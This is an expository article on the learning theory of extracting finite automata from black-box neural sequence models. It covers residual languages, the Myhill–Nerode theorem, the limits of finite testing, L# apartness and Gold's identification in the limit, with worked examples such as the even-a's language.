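# What learning theory allows and forbids when inferring finite automata from black-box sequence models

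## Automata, sequence models and the questions one can ask of a black box

Grammatical inference is the study of how to learn a formal language, meaning a set of strings, from sample strings or from answers to questions about them. The best understood objects in the field are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string symbol by symbol and then accept or reject it. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to take a neural network trained on sequences and reconstruct, from its behaviour, a finite automaton that behaves the same way. They want an automaton because a person can draw a small one and a program can check it exhaustively, neither of which is possible with a network.

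There are theorems on when such a reconstruction can work, how many questions it takes, and when it is hopeless. Many of the positive results depend on an assumption about the source of the answers that a trained network may not satisfy.

### Strings, languages and finite automata

An alphabet Σ is a finite non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, possibly the empty string ε, and Σ* is the set of all strings. A language is any subset of Σ*, regardless of what its strings mean. For example, the valid email addresses form a language, and so do the legal games of chess, with moves as symbols. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) defines a recognizer as any device that takes a string and returns "accept" or "reject". The language it recognizes is the set of strings it accepts.

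A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has an alphabet, a finite set of states, one start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. Take the strings over {a, b} that contain an even number of a's. Two states are enough:

| State | next on a | next on b | accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Odd | Even | yes |
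| Odd | Even | Odd | no |

On the string abba, the machine moves from Even to Odd on the first a, stays in Odd for both b's, and returns to Even on the last a, so it accepts. On abb it ends in Odd and rejects. However long the string, the machine stores only one bit, whether it has read an even or odd number of a's, and that is enough to decide whether the string is in the language.

A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings. Each regular language has one smallest such machine, its minimal DFA. Many simple languages are not regular. Checking that brackets balance, for example, requires counting how many are still open, and that number has no upper limit. A DFA has a fixed number of states, so it can only check balanced brackets correctly up to some depth of nesting.

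### How a network becomes an acceptor

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) defines DFAs and recurrent networks in the same way, as a set of states, an initial state, a function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, and a function that maps a state to an output. A DFA has finitely many states, whereas a recurrent network's states are vectors of real numbers. A recurrent network with a yes/no output is therefore already a kind of automaton, though possibly an infinite one, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) note in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*. A transformer has no state vector of fixed size, because it uses the whole prefix at each step, but as a black box it also takes a string and returns a number.

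A classifier's numerical output is easy to convert into a decision to accept or reject a string. Butoi and colleagues apply a linear map and a logistic function to the network's last hidden vector, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and accept the string if that number is at least ½. This rule determines exactly which strings the network accepts, whatever data it was trained on.

Acceptance is harder to define for a language model, which returns a probability for each possible next token, including a special end-of-string token. In practice, the model gives every string a probability above zero, so it would accept everything if "accepted" meant "possible". Requiring the probability of the whole string to reach a cutoff t > 0 doesn't solve the problem. String probabilities sum to at most 1, so at most 1/t strings can reach the cutoff, and the resulting language is finite even if the model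 has learned an infinite one well.

Weiss and colleagues instead apply the cutoff at each step. They accept a string if every token, including the end-of-string token, has probability at least t given the tokens before it. Suppose a model trained on the even-a's language gives the end-of-string token probability 0.4 after aba and 0.03 after ab, and always gives a and b probabilities above 0.1. With t = 0.1, the model correctly accepts aba and rejects ab. With t = 0.01, it accepts both. Lowering t can only enlarge the language, even though the network stays the same, so a description of a model's language has to include the cutoff. Weiss and colleagues treat t as something to tune, and used 0.1 for one test language and 0.01 for another.

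*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar per-token cutoff but no end token, so every prefix of a valid sequence is also valid. A third approach uses the decoding rule with which the model generates text. Top-k decoding keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest. Each rule gives a set of permitted next tokens at every prefix. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) proposes taking the strings that the rule permits as the language to be learned.

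### Kinds of access

What a learner can hope to find out depends on what it can ask. From weak to strong, the usual kinds of access are these:

1. Random samples. The learner receives strings with their labels and has no say in which strings. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, a survey of automaton learning for software, call this passive learning. Its weakness is that behaviour missing from the record stays missing.
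2. Membership queries. The learner picks any string it likes and finds out whether the string is in the language. With a network this costs one run.
3. Next-symbol labels. For every prefix of a string, the learner finds out whether the prefix is itself in the language and which next symbols can still lead to acceptance.
4. Full probabilities. The learner sees the numbers from which the verdicts above come, before any cutoff.
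5. Internal states. The learner can read the network's hidden vectors or weights.

Next-symbol labels give each prefix x of a string a membership bit and, for each symbol σ, a continuation bit, which is 1 if xσs is in the language for some string s and 0 otherwise. A string of length n over an alphabet of size k therefore carries (k+1)(n+1) bits. In the example language, aba has twelve. The membership bits for ε, a, ab and aba are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The eight continuation bits are all 1, because another a can always make an odd count even, so they don't help the learner separate Even from Odd. In other cases, continuation bits are very informative. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider conjunctions, rules of the form "the second bit is 1 and the fourth is 0", applied to strings of fixed length. A continuation bit of 0 shows that the rule forbids that value at that position, so one positive example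 reveals the whole rule.

A continuation bit depends on infinitely many strings, so no finite number of membership queries can establish that it is 0 without further assumptions. Bhattamishra and colleagues observe that one can read these bits directly from a language model, which gives the permitted next tokens at every prefix. Strictly, this requires that every permitted token can eventually lead to a permitted end of the string. Otherwise, the model might permit a token that leads to no accepted string.

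The list is only roughly ordered because it mixes who chooses the strings with how much information comes back for each. Next-symbol labels on random strings can be less useful than plain answers about strings the learner chooses.

"Black-box access" here means any access to a model except to its internal states. Much of the extraction literature also uses internal states. The method of Weiss and colleagues answers membership queries by running the network, but it searches for mistakes in the proposed automaton by dividing up the space of hidden vectors. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) adapts an algorithm that could not run on a transformer because it searched the hidden states of a recurrent network. Replacing that search with random tests made the algorithm work on anything that returns accept or reject.

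The list omits the equivalence query, in which a learner proposes an automaton and receives either "yes", if it is exactly right, or a counterexample, a string on which it fails. The best-known positive theorem in the field depends on equivalence queries, but no string fed to a network can serve as one.

### Three languages that are easy to confuse

Much imprecise discussion of extraction comes from confusing three objects. The intended language T is the one the network's makers wanted it to recognise. The network language N is the set of strings the network actually accepts, mistakes included. The hypothesis H is the automaton the learner currently proposes.

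Weiss and colleagues give an example in which N differs from T. They trained a recurrent network on a simple pattern for email addresses: a name that starts with a letter, an @, a domain, and one of a few endings. The network scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction method soon found strings that the network misclassified, including 25.net, which has no @. A small DFA can recognize T, but N is apparently much messier. After about three minutes, the learner's hypothesis had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA describes what the network had learned.

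Whether that extraction failed depends on its aim. In faithful extraction, the aim is for H to equal N, errors included, because the point is to find out what the network does. Weiss and colleagues state this aim when they ask for an automaton that classifies strings in a way "observably equivalent" to the network. In rule recovery, the aim is for H to equal T, and the network is treated as an imperfect source of information about T. An automaton that rejects 25.net is therefore wrong if the aim is faithful extraction, but right if the aim is to recover the rule.

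Vafa and colleagues ask whether N equals T. In their definition, a model recovers a DFA only if, after every valid sequence, it can generate exactly the continuations the DFA allows. They use an invented game to show that a model can fall far short of this and still look excellent. The game has seven columns that hold up to n disks each. Players take turns dropping disks, and a move is legal if its column is not full. When n is 1,000, a model that ignores the board and gives each column probability 1/7 proposes only legal moves in more than 99% of positions. With any cutoff below 1/7, this model's N is the set of all strings, whose minimal DFA has one state. The minimal DFA for T must track the number of disks in each column, which takes 1001⁷ + 1 states, about 10²¹. If we extracted a DFA from this model with perfect fidelity, we would get the one-state machine and learn nothing about the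 game from it.

The same gap appears in trained models. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, where T comes from a real map with 4,580 intersections. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time. But the street map implied by their output contained streets with physically impossible orientations, and their route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

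A guarantee about H and N therefore does not carry over to T by itself. However, if H and N disagree on a fraction ε of strings under some distribution, and N and T disagree on a fraction η, then H and T disagree on at most a fraction ε + η, provided all three fractions are measured under the same distribution. A perfect test score is evidence that η is small on strings like the test strings, but 25.net was not much like them.

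### Approximate guarantees and stubborn errors

The standard guarantee for approximate learning comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a model Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) states it compactly. Given a distribution D over strings and two small numbers, ε and δ, a PAC guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of strings drawn from D. The δ allows for the chance that the learner's sample is unrepresentative.

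The value of such a promise depends on D. Suppose T consists of the strings over {a, b} without 31 a's in a row, and D picks strings of length 100 uniformly at random. Such a run can start at 70 places, each with probability 2⁻³¹, so the hypothesis "accept everything" errs on fewer than one string in 25 million. It passes any realistic test under D but misses the single restriction that defines T.

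The answers themselves can also be wrong. If a teacher made random errors, a learner could ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. This does not help with a network classifier run under fixed conditions, which will accept 25.net every time. An error that stays the same however often the question is repeated is called a persistent error. Accepting 25.net is an error only relative to T. The network's answers about N are always correct, since N is by definition whatever the network accepts.

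### What the theorems take for granted

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) states that if all membership and equivalence queries in L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a DFA, "are answered according to a given regular language", the algorithm ends with the minimal DFA for that language after polynomially many steps. Ali and colleagues list three assumptions behind this style of learning: the system can be modelled as a finite automaton, its alphabet is known and fixed, and a teacher knows the system. For a neural network, all but the alphabet assumption are problematic.

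Whether N is regular depends on whether N refers to the abstract architecture or its implementation on a real computer. Weiss and colleagues warn that some recurrent architectures can count, in which case there may be no DFA that suffices. But a real computer stores each number in finitely many bits, and *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) shows that under finite precision the recurrent models it studies recognize only regular languages. Even then, the automaton may be too large to use, since a hidden state of 50 numbers with 32 bits each can take 2¹⁶⁰⁰ values.

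The languages a transformer can recognize also depend on its architecture. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings (the added signals that mark where in the string a token stands). Used as yes/no classifiers, these are equivalent to DFAs without nontrivial loops, in which a run that leaves a state never returns to it. The two-state machine for even a's moves back and forth between Even and Odd, so no transformer of this type can recognize its language at all lengths. The transformer's N is still regular, but it differs from the even-a's language. Experiments in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) fit this theory. Transformers of this type, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500,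 consistently failed on languages outside the class they can recognize in theory, while LSTMs, a common recurrent design, were perfect on every task.

That theorem does not apply to transformers with positional encodings, but the ones that Butoi and colleagues trained on the opposite of the example, strings with an odd number of 1s, still did poorly. Trained on lengths up to 40 and tested on lengths up to 500, they averaged 56% accuracy, and the best reached 60%, on test data where guessing gives about 50%. The best recurrent networks scored 100%.

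When a learner queries a network, the network acts as a teacher whose language may not be regular, or may be regular but require an extremely large number of states. This teacher cannot confirm that a hypothesis is right, and if the aim is to learn T, some of its answers are wrong and repeating the query does not correct them. The classical theorems assume a teacher with none of these defects. The question is how much of each theorem still holds when the teacher is a network.

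## What a state is, and what finite testing can show about the number of states

A black box takes a string and returns a yes-or-no answer without revealing any states, so any claim about how many states a network has needs a definition of a state that uses only those answers. John Myhill and Anil Nerode supplied one in 1957. Two years later, Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* presented both men's versions. It describes an automaton as a closed box with a typewriter keyboard. The user makes a membership query by typing a string and pressing an "end of question" button, and a light then shows "yes" or "no".

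### States as sets of continuations

The residual language of a prefix x in a language L is the set of all strings z for which xz is in L. Two prefixes x and y are equivalent if they have the same residual language. If they are not equivalent, there is a string z, called a distinguishing suffix, for which exactly one of xz and yz is in L.

In the language of strings with an even number of a's, the residual of the empty string ε is the language itself. The residual of a is the set of strings with an odd number of a's. Every other prefix has one of these two residuals, so there are two equivalence classes, and they correspond to the states Even and Odd. A table of prefixes against suffixes makes this visible. An entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language:

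| prefix | ε | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The full table has a row and a column for every string. The row of x is the residual of x, written in 0s and 1s, and the states are the distinct rows.

This definition does not depend on hidden vectors. A recurrent network may hold different vectors after bb and at the start, but if no continuation separates the two prefixes, they lead to the same state. Whether the vectors correspond to the states has to be tested empirically, with access to the network's internals. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* reports such a test, in which a linear classifier was trained to predict the DFA's current state from a transformer's internal vectors. On two languages that the transformers had learned perfectly, the states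 were linearly separable. On a third, whose DFA can return to a state it has left, the best model reached 98.3% accuracy per token, and its vectors did not fully separate the states.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

By the theorem, a language L is regular if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The number of classes is then the number of states in the smallest DFA that accepts L, and that DFA is unique except for the names of its states.

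To prove the first direction, suppose a DFA with n states accepts L. If the prefixes x and y lead to the same state, then xz and yz also lead to the same state for any string z, so L contains either both or neither. Prefixes that share a state are therefore equivalent, and there are at most n classes.

Conversely, if the prefixes fall into k classes, we can build a DFA for L with one state per class. It starts in the class of ε. From the class of x, the symbol σ leads to the class of xσ. The class of x is accepting if x is in L. These rules give the same result for any other member y of the class. If some z separated xσ from yσ, then σz would separate x from y, which is impossible because x and y are equivalent. The empty suffix doesn't separate them either, so L contains both or neither. After reading a string w, the DFA is in the class of w, so it accepts exactly when w is in L.

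This machine has k states, and by the first half of the proof no DFA for L has fewer. In any other DFA for L with k states, each class needs at least one state of its own, so each has exactly one. The states of the two machines therefore match one to one, and so do their transitions, because the symbol σ must lead from the class of x to the class of xσ.

Given a DFA, one can find the minimal equivalent by merging equivalent states, which takes polynomial time in the number of states, according to *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019). Vafa and colleagues also rely on a known DFA in their test for world models, which is based on the theorem. The test checks whether a model treats prefixes alike when the true DFA sends them to the same state and distinguishes them when it sends them to different states. A learner with only a black box has no true DFA to consult and must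 work from a finite part of the infinite table.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Some languages have infinitely many distinct rows. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

| prefix | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aaa | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal continues indefinitely because, whenever i and j are different, the suffix bⁱ completes aⁱ but not aʲ. No two of the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on are therefore equivalent, so by the theorem no DFA accepts the language. Rabin and Scott use the same argument to show that no DFA accepts the language of strings that have a 1 with equally many 0s on each side.

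A finite part of this table can prove a lower bound on the number of states for any black box that gives those answers, and later answers cannot overturn it. If k prefixes have k different rows, every DFA for the language must send them to k different states, because prefixes that share a state get the same verdict after every suffix. Suppose the learner starts with all k prefixes in one group and adds a suffix only if it splits some group. Every prefix is then alone after at most k − 1 suffixes, so k(k − 1) answers are enough to prove that the language needs at least k states, provided the learner picks the right strings.

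Finite testing alone cannot set an upper limit on the number of states. Edward Moore proved this in 1956 for sequential machines, devices with finitely many states that turn inputs into outputs. For any machine and any "multiple experiment" on it, other machines would have given the same outcome, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the first (quoted in Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*). A multiple experiment uses several copies of the machine, all started in the same state, which corresponds to restarting a network for each new string.

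Moore argued that a finite set of observations yields a list of states and transitions that may be the whole machine or only part of a larger one, and the observations would be the same either way. For acceptors, one can build the larger machine explicitly. Let H be any DFA that fits the answers so far, and let m be the length of the longest string tested. The larger machine adds a counter to H that detects when the input has passed m symbols, and from then on it accepts whatever H rejects and rejects whatever H accepts. It still has finitely many states and fits every recorded answer, yet it disagrees with H on every string longer than m. As Fields puts it, finite observations can set a lower bound on the size of a system's state space but never an upper bound. One can still adopt the smallest machine that fits as a working hypothesis, but *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) stresses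 that the next output may be a complete surprise.

Finite testing can't even settle whether a network's language is regular. Any finite record is consistent with a regular language, the set of strings recorded as accepted, because every finite set of strings is regular. It is also consistent with a non-regular language, which contains those same strings plus every string of the form aⁿbⁿ that is longer than any string tested. A claim that the network's language is or isn't regular therefore needs other support, such as a theorem about the architecture.

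If a bound on the number of states is known in advance, finite testing can identify a machine's language. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves that if any string distinguishes two states of an n-state DFA, then one of length at most n − 2 does. Two machines with two states each have four states between them, so if their languages differ, they differ on a string of at most two symbols. If the box over {a, b} is known to hold a two-state machine, its answers on the seven strings ε, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb are therefore enough to identify its language. Fixed-precision networks also have a bound, but it is far too large to help here.

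### Apartness

If testing can establish only differences, a learner can organize its records around them. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in the L# algorithm. L# stores all its observations in a tree, where each tested string is a path from the root and each prefix is a node. Two nodes are apart if the tree contains a suffix, called the witness, that follows both and gives different results. L# was designed for Mealy machines, which give an output after every symbol, but the definition also applies to acceptors if the accept-or-reject verdict is treated as the output.

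The term "apartness" comes from constructive mathematics and goes back to L. E. J. Brouwer's work on real numbers. If two numbers differ, computing enough decimal places will eventually prove it, but no number of matching digits proves that they are equal. The same is true of prefixes. If two nodes are apart in the tree, they lead to different states of the hidden machine, and further observations can only add to the list of such pairs. If they are not apart, they may lead to the same state, or the suffix that would distinguish them may not have been tried yet.

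Vaandrager and colleagues use this one-sided relation to rule out matches between nodes. Suppose a suffix separates the nodes r and r′, and the learner queries the same suffix after a third node q. Whatever the answer, q is then apart from at least one of r and r′. In the even-a's language, for example, ε and a are apart, with the empty suffix as witness. One query on ab returns "reject", so ab is apart from ε, and a is the only possible match left of the two.

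L# keeps a set of nodes, called the basis, that are all apart from one another. Its size is a proven lower bound on the number of states. The nodes one symbol beyond the basis form the frontier. To propose an automaton, the algorithm guesses that each frontier node represents the same state as some basis node from which it is not apart, and redirects it there. Vaandrager and colleagues prove that the proposal is correct under three conditions: the learner has tried every symbol from every basis node, each frontier node is apart from all basis nodes but one, and the basis has as many nodes as the hidden machine has inequivalent states. The learner can verify the first two by inspecting its tree, but not the third, because that would require an upper bound on the number of states, which finite testing alone cannot provide.

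### A network that is right up to length 20

A network over {a, b} might accept strings of up to 20 symbols exactly when they have an even number of a's, and reject every longer string. An input limit in the surrounding software alone could cause this. The intended language T, which contains all strings with an even number of a's, needs two states. The network's language N is finite and therefore regular, and counting its distinct residuals gives the number of states in its minimal DFA.

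What can follow a prefix depends on whether its number of a's is even or odd and on how many symbols are left before the limit:

| prefixes | accepted continuations | states |
|---|---|---|
| ε | even number of a's, up to 20 symbols | 1 |
| lengths 1 to 19 | even or odd number of a's, up to the symbols left | 2 × 19 = 38 |
| length 20, even | only the empty string | 1 |
| length 20, odd, and all longer prefixes | none | 1 |

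The total is 41 states, all distinct. The empty suffix separates the even prefixes within the limit from everything else. Of two even prefixes with different lengths, the shorter one, of length i, is accepted after 20 − i more b's, and the longer one isn't. An odd prefix of length i, up to 19, is accepted after an a followed by 19 − i b's, but longer odd prefixes and prefixes from the last row aren't. For a cut-off at length m, the same count gives 1 + 2(m − 1) + 1 + 1 = 2m + 1 states, so a cut-off at 1,000 gives 2,001.

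If a tester tries all 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 symbols, the two-state machine fits every answer, so these tests prove only that N needs at least two states. The tester then tries b²¹, and the network rejects it, having accepted ε, b, bb and so on up to b²⁰. If bⁱ and bʲ, with i < j ≤ 21, led to the same state, the network would have to give the same answer after 21 − j more b's were added to each. But the second string becomes b²¹, which the network rejects, while the first is still shorter than 21 symbols, so the network accepts it. No two of the 22 prefixes from ε to b²¹ can therefore share a state, which raises the proven lower bound from 2 to 22.

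Two million questions failed to distinguish the nodes ε and b, but the next one showed that they are apart in L#'s sense, with b²⁰ as the witness. So a lower bound that has long stopped growing is weak evidence that the learner has found all the states, at least when the new questions resemble the old ones. A learner that knows which strings to test can prove that all 41 states are distinct with a table of 41 prefixes and 40 suffixes, which has 1,640 entries.

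### Does the larger machine describe the network, or only its failure?

One could argue that the two-state machine describes what the network does better than the 41-state machine. The network seems to have learned a two-state rule and then to stop working, and 39 of the 41 states are there to record where it stops.

At every length above 20, the two-state machine mispredicts the network on exactly half of all strings, because it accepts those with an even number of a's and the network rejects them. The large machine always predicts the network correctly, so its extra states are noise only if the aim is to recover T.

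The objection is stronger against treating the number of states as a measure of what the network has learned. A network that follows the rule up to length 1,000 is clearly better than one that follows it only up to length 20, yet its minimal DFA has 2,001 states instead of 41. The number keeps growing as the network improves, then drops to 2 when the network is perfect. The count also doesn't show what kind of rule lies underneath. If aⁿbⁿ is cut off at length 20, the minimal DFA has 22 states: 11 for the prefixes of zero to ten a's, 10 for the numbers of b's still needed once the b's have begun, and one for failure. The truncated version of a language that no DFA can accept therefore needs only about half as many states as the truncated version of a two-state language.

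The number of states a DFA needs can depend even on the direction in which it reads the string. A DFA needs 12 states to check whether the tenth symbol of a string over {a, b} is an a. Reversing this language gives the strings whose tenth symbol from the end is an a. That rule is just as easy to state, but a DFA for it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols at every point in the string.

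A DFA can count only by using more states, so the natural remedy is to keep the count outside the automaton. *Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages* (Santean, Campeanu and Yu, 2001) studies automata that accept every word of a finite language and may also accept words longer than any in it. The two-state machine is a cover automaton for N. Together with the number 20, it carries the same information as the 41-state machine but keeps the rule separate from the limit. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the automaton must accept one set of strings and reject another but may accept or reject any others.

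For this example, "two states, up to length 20" seems the best description of N. It is also easier to learn, since learning the 41-state machine requires separate evidence for each state. Storing such evidence takes space. Vaandrager and colleagues report that their prototype handled machines with hundreds of states but failed on an industrial one with 3,410 states and 78 input symbols, whose observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

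The short description has two weaknesses. First, by Moore's argument, "rejects everything longer than 20" is a conjecture, however many long strings the tester has seen rejected. Second, the description works only if the errors are confined to strings above some length, but the email network wrongly accepted 25.net, which has only six symbols.

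## Gold's identification in the limit

No finite set of answers can prove that a learner has found every state. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a standard of success that requires no such proof. The learner's guesses only have to be correct from some point on, and the learner does not have to detect when it has reached that point.

### An endless guessing game

In Gold's model, a learner tries to infer an unknown target language K that belongs to a known class, such as all regular languages over {a, b}. It receives an infinite sequence of data about K, called a presentation, and guesses a language after each item. It identifies K in the limit if, on every permitted presentation of K, it changes its guess only finitely often and its final guess is K. A class is identifiable in the limit if a single learner can do this for every language in the class.

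Presentations come in two main kinds. A text lists all the strings in K, in any order and possibly with repeats. An informant lists every string over the alphabet and labels each one "in K" or "not in K".

The finite languages are identifiable from text. The learner guesses the set of strings it has seen so far, and once every string of K has appeared, that guess is correct and never changes. But the learner can't determine when it has reached that point, because the next item might still be new.

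### Why positive strings are not enough

Gold proved that adding a single infinite language to the finite ones makes the class unidentifiable from text. Suppose a learner identifies every finite language and also an infinite language L, with strings s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. An adversary can build a text for L that defeats it:

1. The adversary presents s₁ over and over. This could be a text for {s₁}, so the learner must eventually guess {s₁}.
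2. The adversary then presents s₂ over and over. The whole sequence could now be a text for {s₁, s₂}, so the learner must eventually guess that.
3. The adversary goes on to s₃, and so on through all of L.

The sequence contains every string of L, so it is a text for L. But the learner guesses a new finite language at every stage and so never settles on L, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies L. The class of regular languages contains all finite languages and many infinite ones, so it is not identifiable from text.

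The adversary can succeed without the repeats. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example that uses sets of integers in place of languages. The class contains all arithmetic progressions that are infinite in one or both directions. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 up". It then adds −1 and continues upwards until the guess is "all integers from −1 up", then adds −2, and so on. The target is the set of all integers, so the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

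Identification from text is difficult because a learner can discover from a text that its guess is too small, but not that it is too large. Dana Angluin found an exact condition for identifiability in 1980. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that ignores computability. A countable class is identifiable from text if and only if each language L in it has a "tell-tale", a finite subset of L that is not contained in any language of the class that is a proper subset of L. An infinite regular language has no tell-tale among the regular languages, because any finite subset of it is itself a smaller regular language.

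If the learner knows that K needs at most n states, the class is finite and therefore identifiable from text, but the tell-tales can still be very large. Mansouri and colleagues consider the language of all strings over two letters, together with every language that lacks exactly one string w shorter than ℓ. Each of these languages needs at most ℓ + 1 states. A tell-tale for the language of all strings must contain every string shorter than ℓ, because if it omitted some w, the language lacking only w would also contain the whole tell-tale. For ℓ = 20, the tell-tale must contain at least 1,048,575 strings, even though each language needs at most 21 states.

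### Why labels are enough

With an informant, a learner can identify any regular language in the limit by listing all DFAs, smallest first, and always guessing the first one that agrees with every label so far.

Suppose the first correct DFA is number k. Each of the k − 1 DFAs before it misclassifies at least one string. The informant eventually labels that string, which rules the DFA out. Once all k − 1 are ruled out, the learner guesses number k, and no later label can contradict it.

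Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove the same for any countable list of languages when the learner can make a membership query at each step. Their learner queries all strings in a fixed order, so the time it takes to settle on a correct answer depends on the target but not on the order in which an adversary presents examples. Neither proof guarantees a fast search, since finding a small automaton that fits a set of labels can be very hard.

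### Networks as informants and as texts

With membership queries, the learner can run the network on ε, a, b, aa and so on, and record whether it accepts each string. This gives the learner an informant for N, the language the network accepts. Gold's negative theorem therefore does not apply, because it concerns learning from positive examples alone. If N is regular, the learner will identify it in the limit, including any errors the network makes on the language it was trained to recognize.

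If the network recognizes the even-a's language perfectly, the learner settles on its final guess within seven answers. If the network is right only up to length 20, the two-state guess fits every string up to that length, but the second string longer than that refutes it. The learner then tries larger machines until it settles on the one with 41 states.

A learner that sees only a language model's output is at a disadvantage because it receives only positive examples, which Gold calls a text. Plain sampling gives a text for the set of all strings, because every string has nonzero probability. A decoding rule that drops improbable tokens gives a text for the strings it permits. By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify every regular language from every such text. But the theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the order of the strings, whereas a model samples them at random.

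### What random text restores

James Horning showed in *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969) that random sampling can make up for the missing labels when learning grammars that attach probabilities to their rules. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives a more general proof for any class of languages that a program can list, provided the program can also decide whether a given string belongs to each language. Each language has a computable probability distribution that gives positive probability to all of its strings and no others, and the samples are drawn independently from the target language's distribution. A single learner then identifies any language in the class with probability 1.

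The proof treats a string's absence from the sample as evidence that the string is not in the language. A string with probability p is missing from m samples with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is one in a million, that is 37% after a million samples but only about 0.005% after ten million. Because the learner knows the distributions, it can calculate a sample size d(n) large enough that, whichever of the first n languages on its list is the target, the chance of missing any of the target's strings among the first n strings is below 2⁻ⁿ. Given m samples, the learner takes the largest n for which d(n) is at most m. It treats those of the first n strings that have appeared as accepted and the others as rejected, then guesses the first language on its list that agrees.

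The error probabilities 2⁻ⁿ have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many of these errors occur, with probability 1. After the last error, the learner is in the same position as one with an informant.

The samples don't have to be independent. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* extends the proof to stationary processes in which the long-run frequency of each string matches its probability. But the learner needs to know something about the probabilities. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, require a computable lower bound on the probability of each string in each language.

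Without any such knowledge, random text does not make the regular languages identifiable. Angluin's 1988 Yale report, *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*, treats this case. An adversary can build Gold's bad text into the distribution. If only s₁ could appear, the learner would very probably guess {s₁} by some time m₁, so the adversary makes all other strings too rare to be likely to appear by then. It then fixes the relative probabilities of s₁ and s₂. If only those two strings could appear, the learner would very probably guess {s₁, s₂} by some later time m₂, so the adversary makes the remaining strings rarer still. Repeating this gives one fixed distribution over an infinite language. The learner is probably wrong at each of infinitely many times, so it can't settle on the right answer with probability 1.

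For a language model, the decoding rule can provide the missing lower bound on each string's probability. Suppose the sampler drops every token whose probability is below t and rescales the rest. A permitted string of n tokens has probability at least tⁿ⁺¹, counting the end-of-string token. This bound holds for any model, so if the permitted language is regular, independent samples identify it in the limit with probability 1.

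With t = 0.1, however, a string of six tokens might have a probability of only one in ten million. The learner would then need about 30 million samples before the string's absence is significant at the 95% level, whereas a single membership query would determine whether the string is in the language.

### Stopping, settling and a single wrong label

Even with a perfect informant, the learner can't determine when it has finished, because a larger machine could always have given the same answers so far. Identification in the limit therefore never establishes that the current automaton can be relied on.

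If N is not regular, every DFA on the learner's list misclassifies some string, so the learner eventually rejects each one and never converges. A learner of another design might converge to a DFA, but that DFA would also misclassify some string.

One could ask for the best approximation instead. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) drops the assumption that the data come from a language in the class and looks for the language with the smallest error. If such a language exists, learning can be exponentially fast, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily slow. This error measure is of little use for extraction because it counts only sampled strings that the guess excludes, so guessing "all strings" scores perfectly. If it also counted false acceptances, a non-regular N would generally have no best DFA. When every string has positive probability, every DFA has some error, and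 another DFA that matches N on all strings up to a large enough length has less.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem if the aim is to recover T. Suppose the learner knows that at most one label in the infinite presentation is wrong. Take any string w, and let T′ be T with the membership of w reversed. T′ is also regular, because a DFA needs only finitely many extra states to check for one string. An informant that labels every string correctly for T′ is also an informant for T with one wrong label, the one on w. The learner sees the same sequence in both cases, so it makes the same guesses and fails in at least one. More data cannot help, because the sequence already contains every string.

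A network that accepts 25.net could thus be a faulty recognizer of email addresses, or a perfect recognizer of "email addresses and 25.net". A preference for small automata may favour the intended rule. In the even-a's language, for example, changing whether one six-symbol string is accepted raises the number of states from two to nine. But this preference is an assumption about T that the labels cannot justify.

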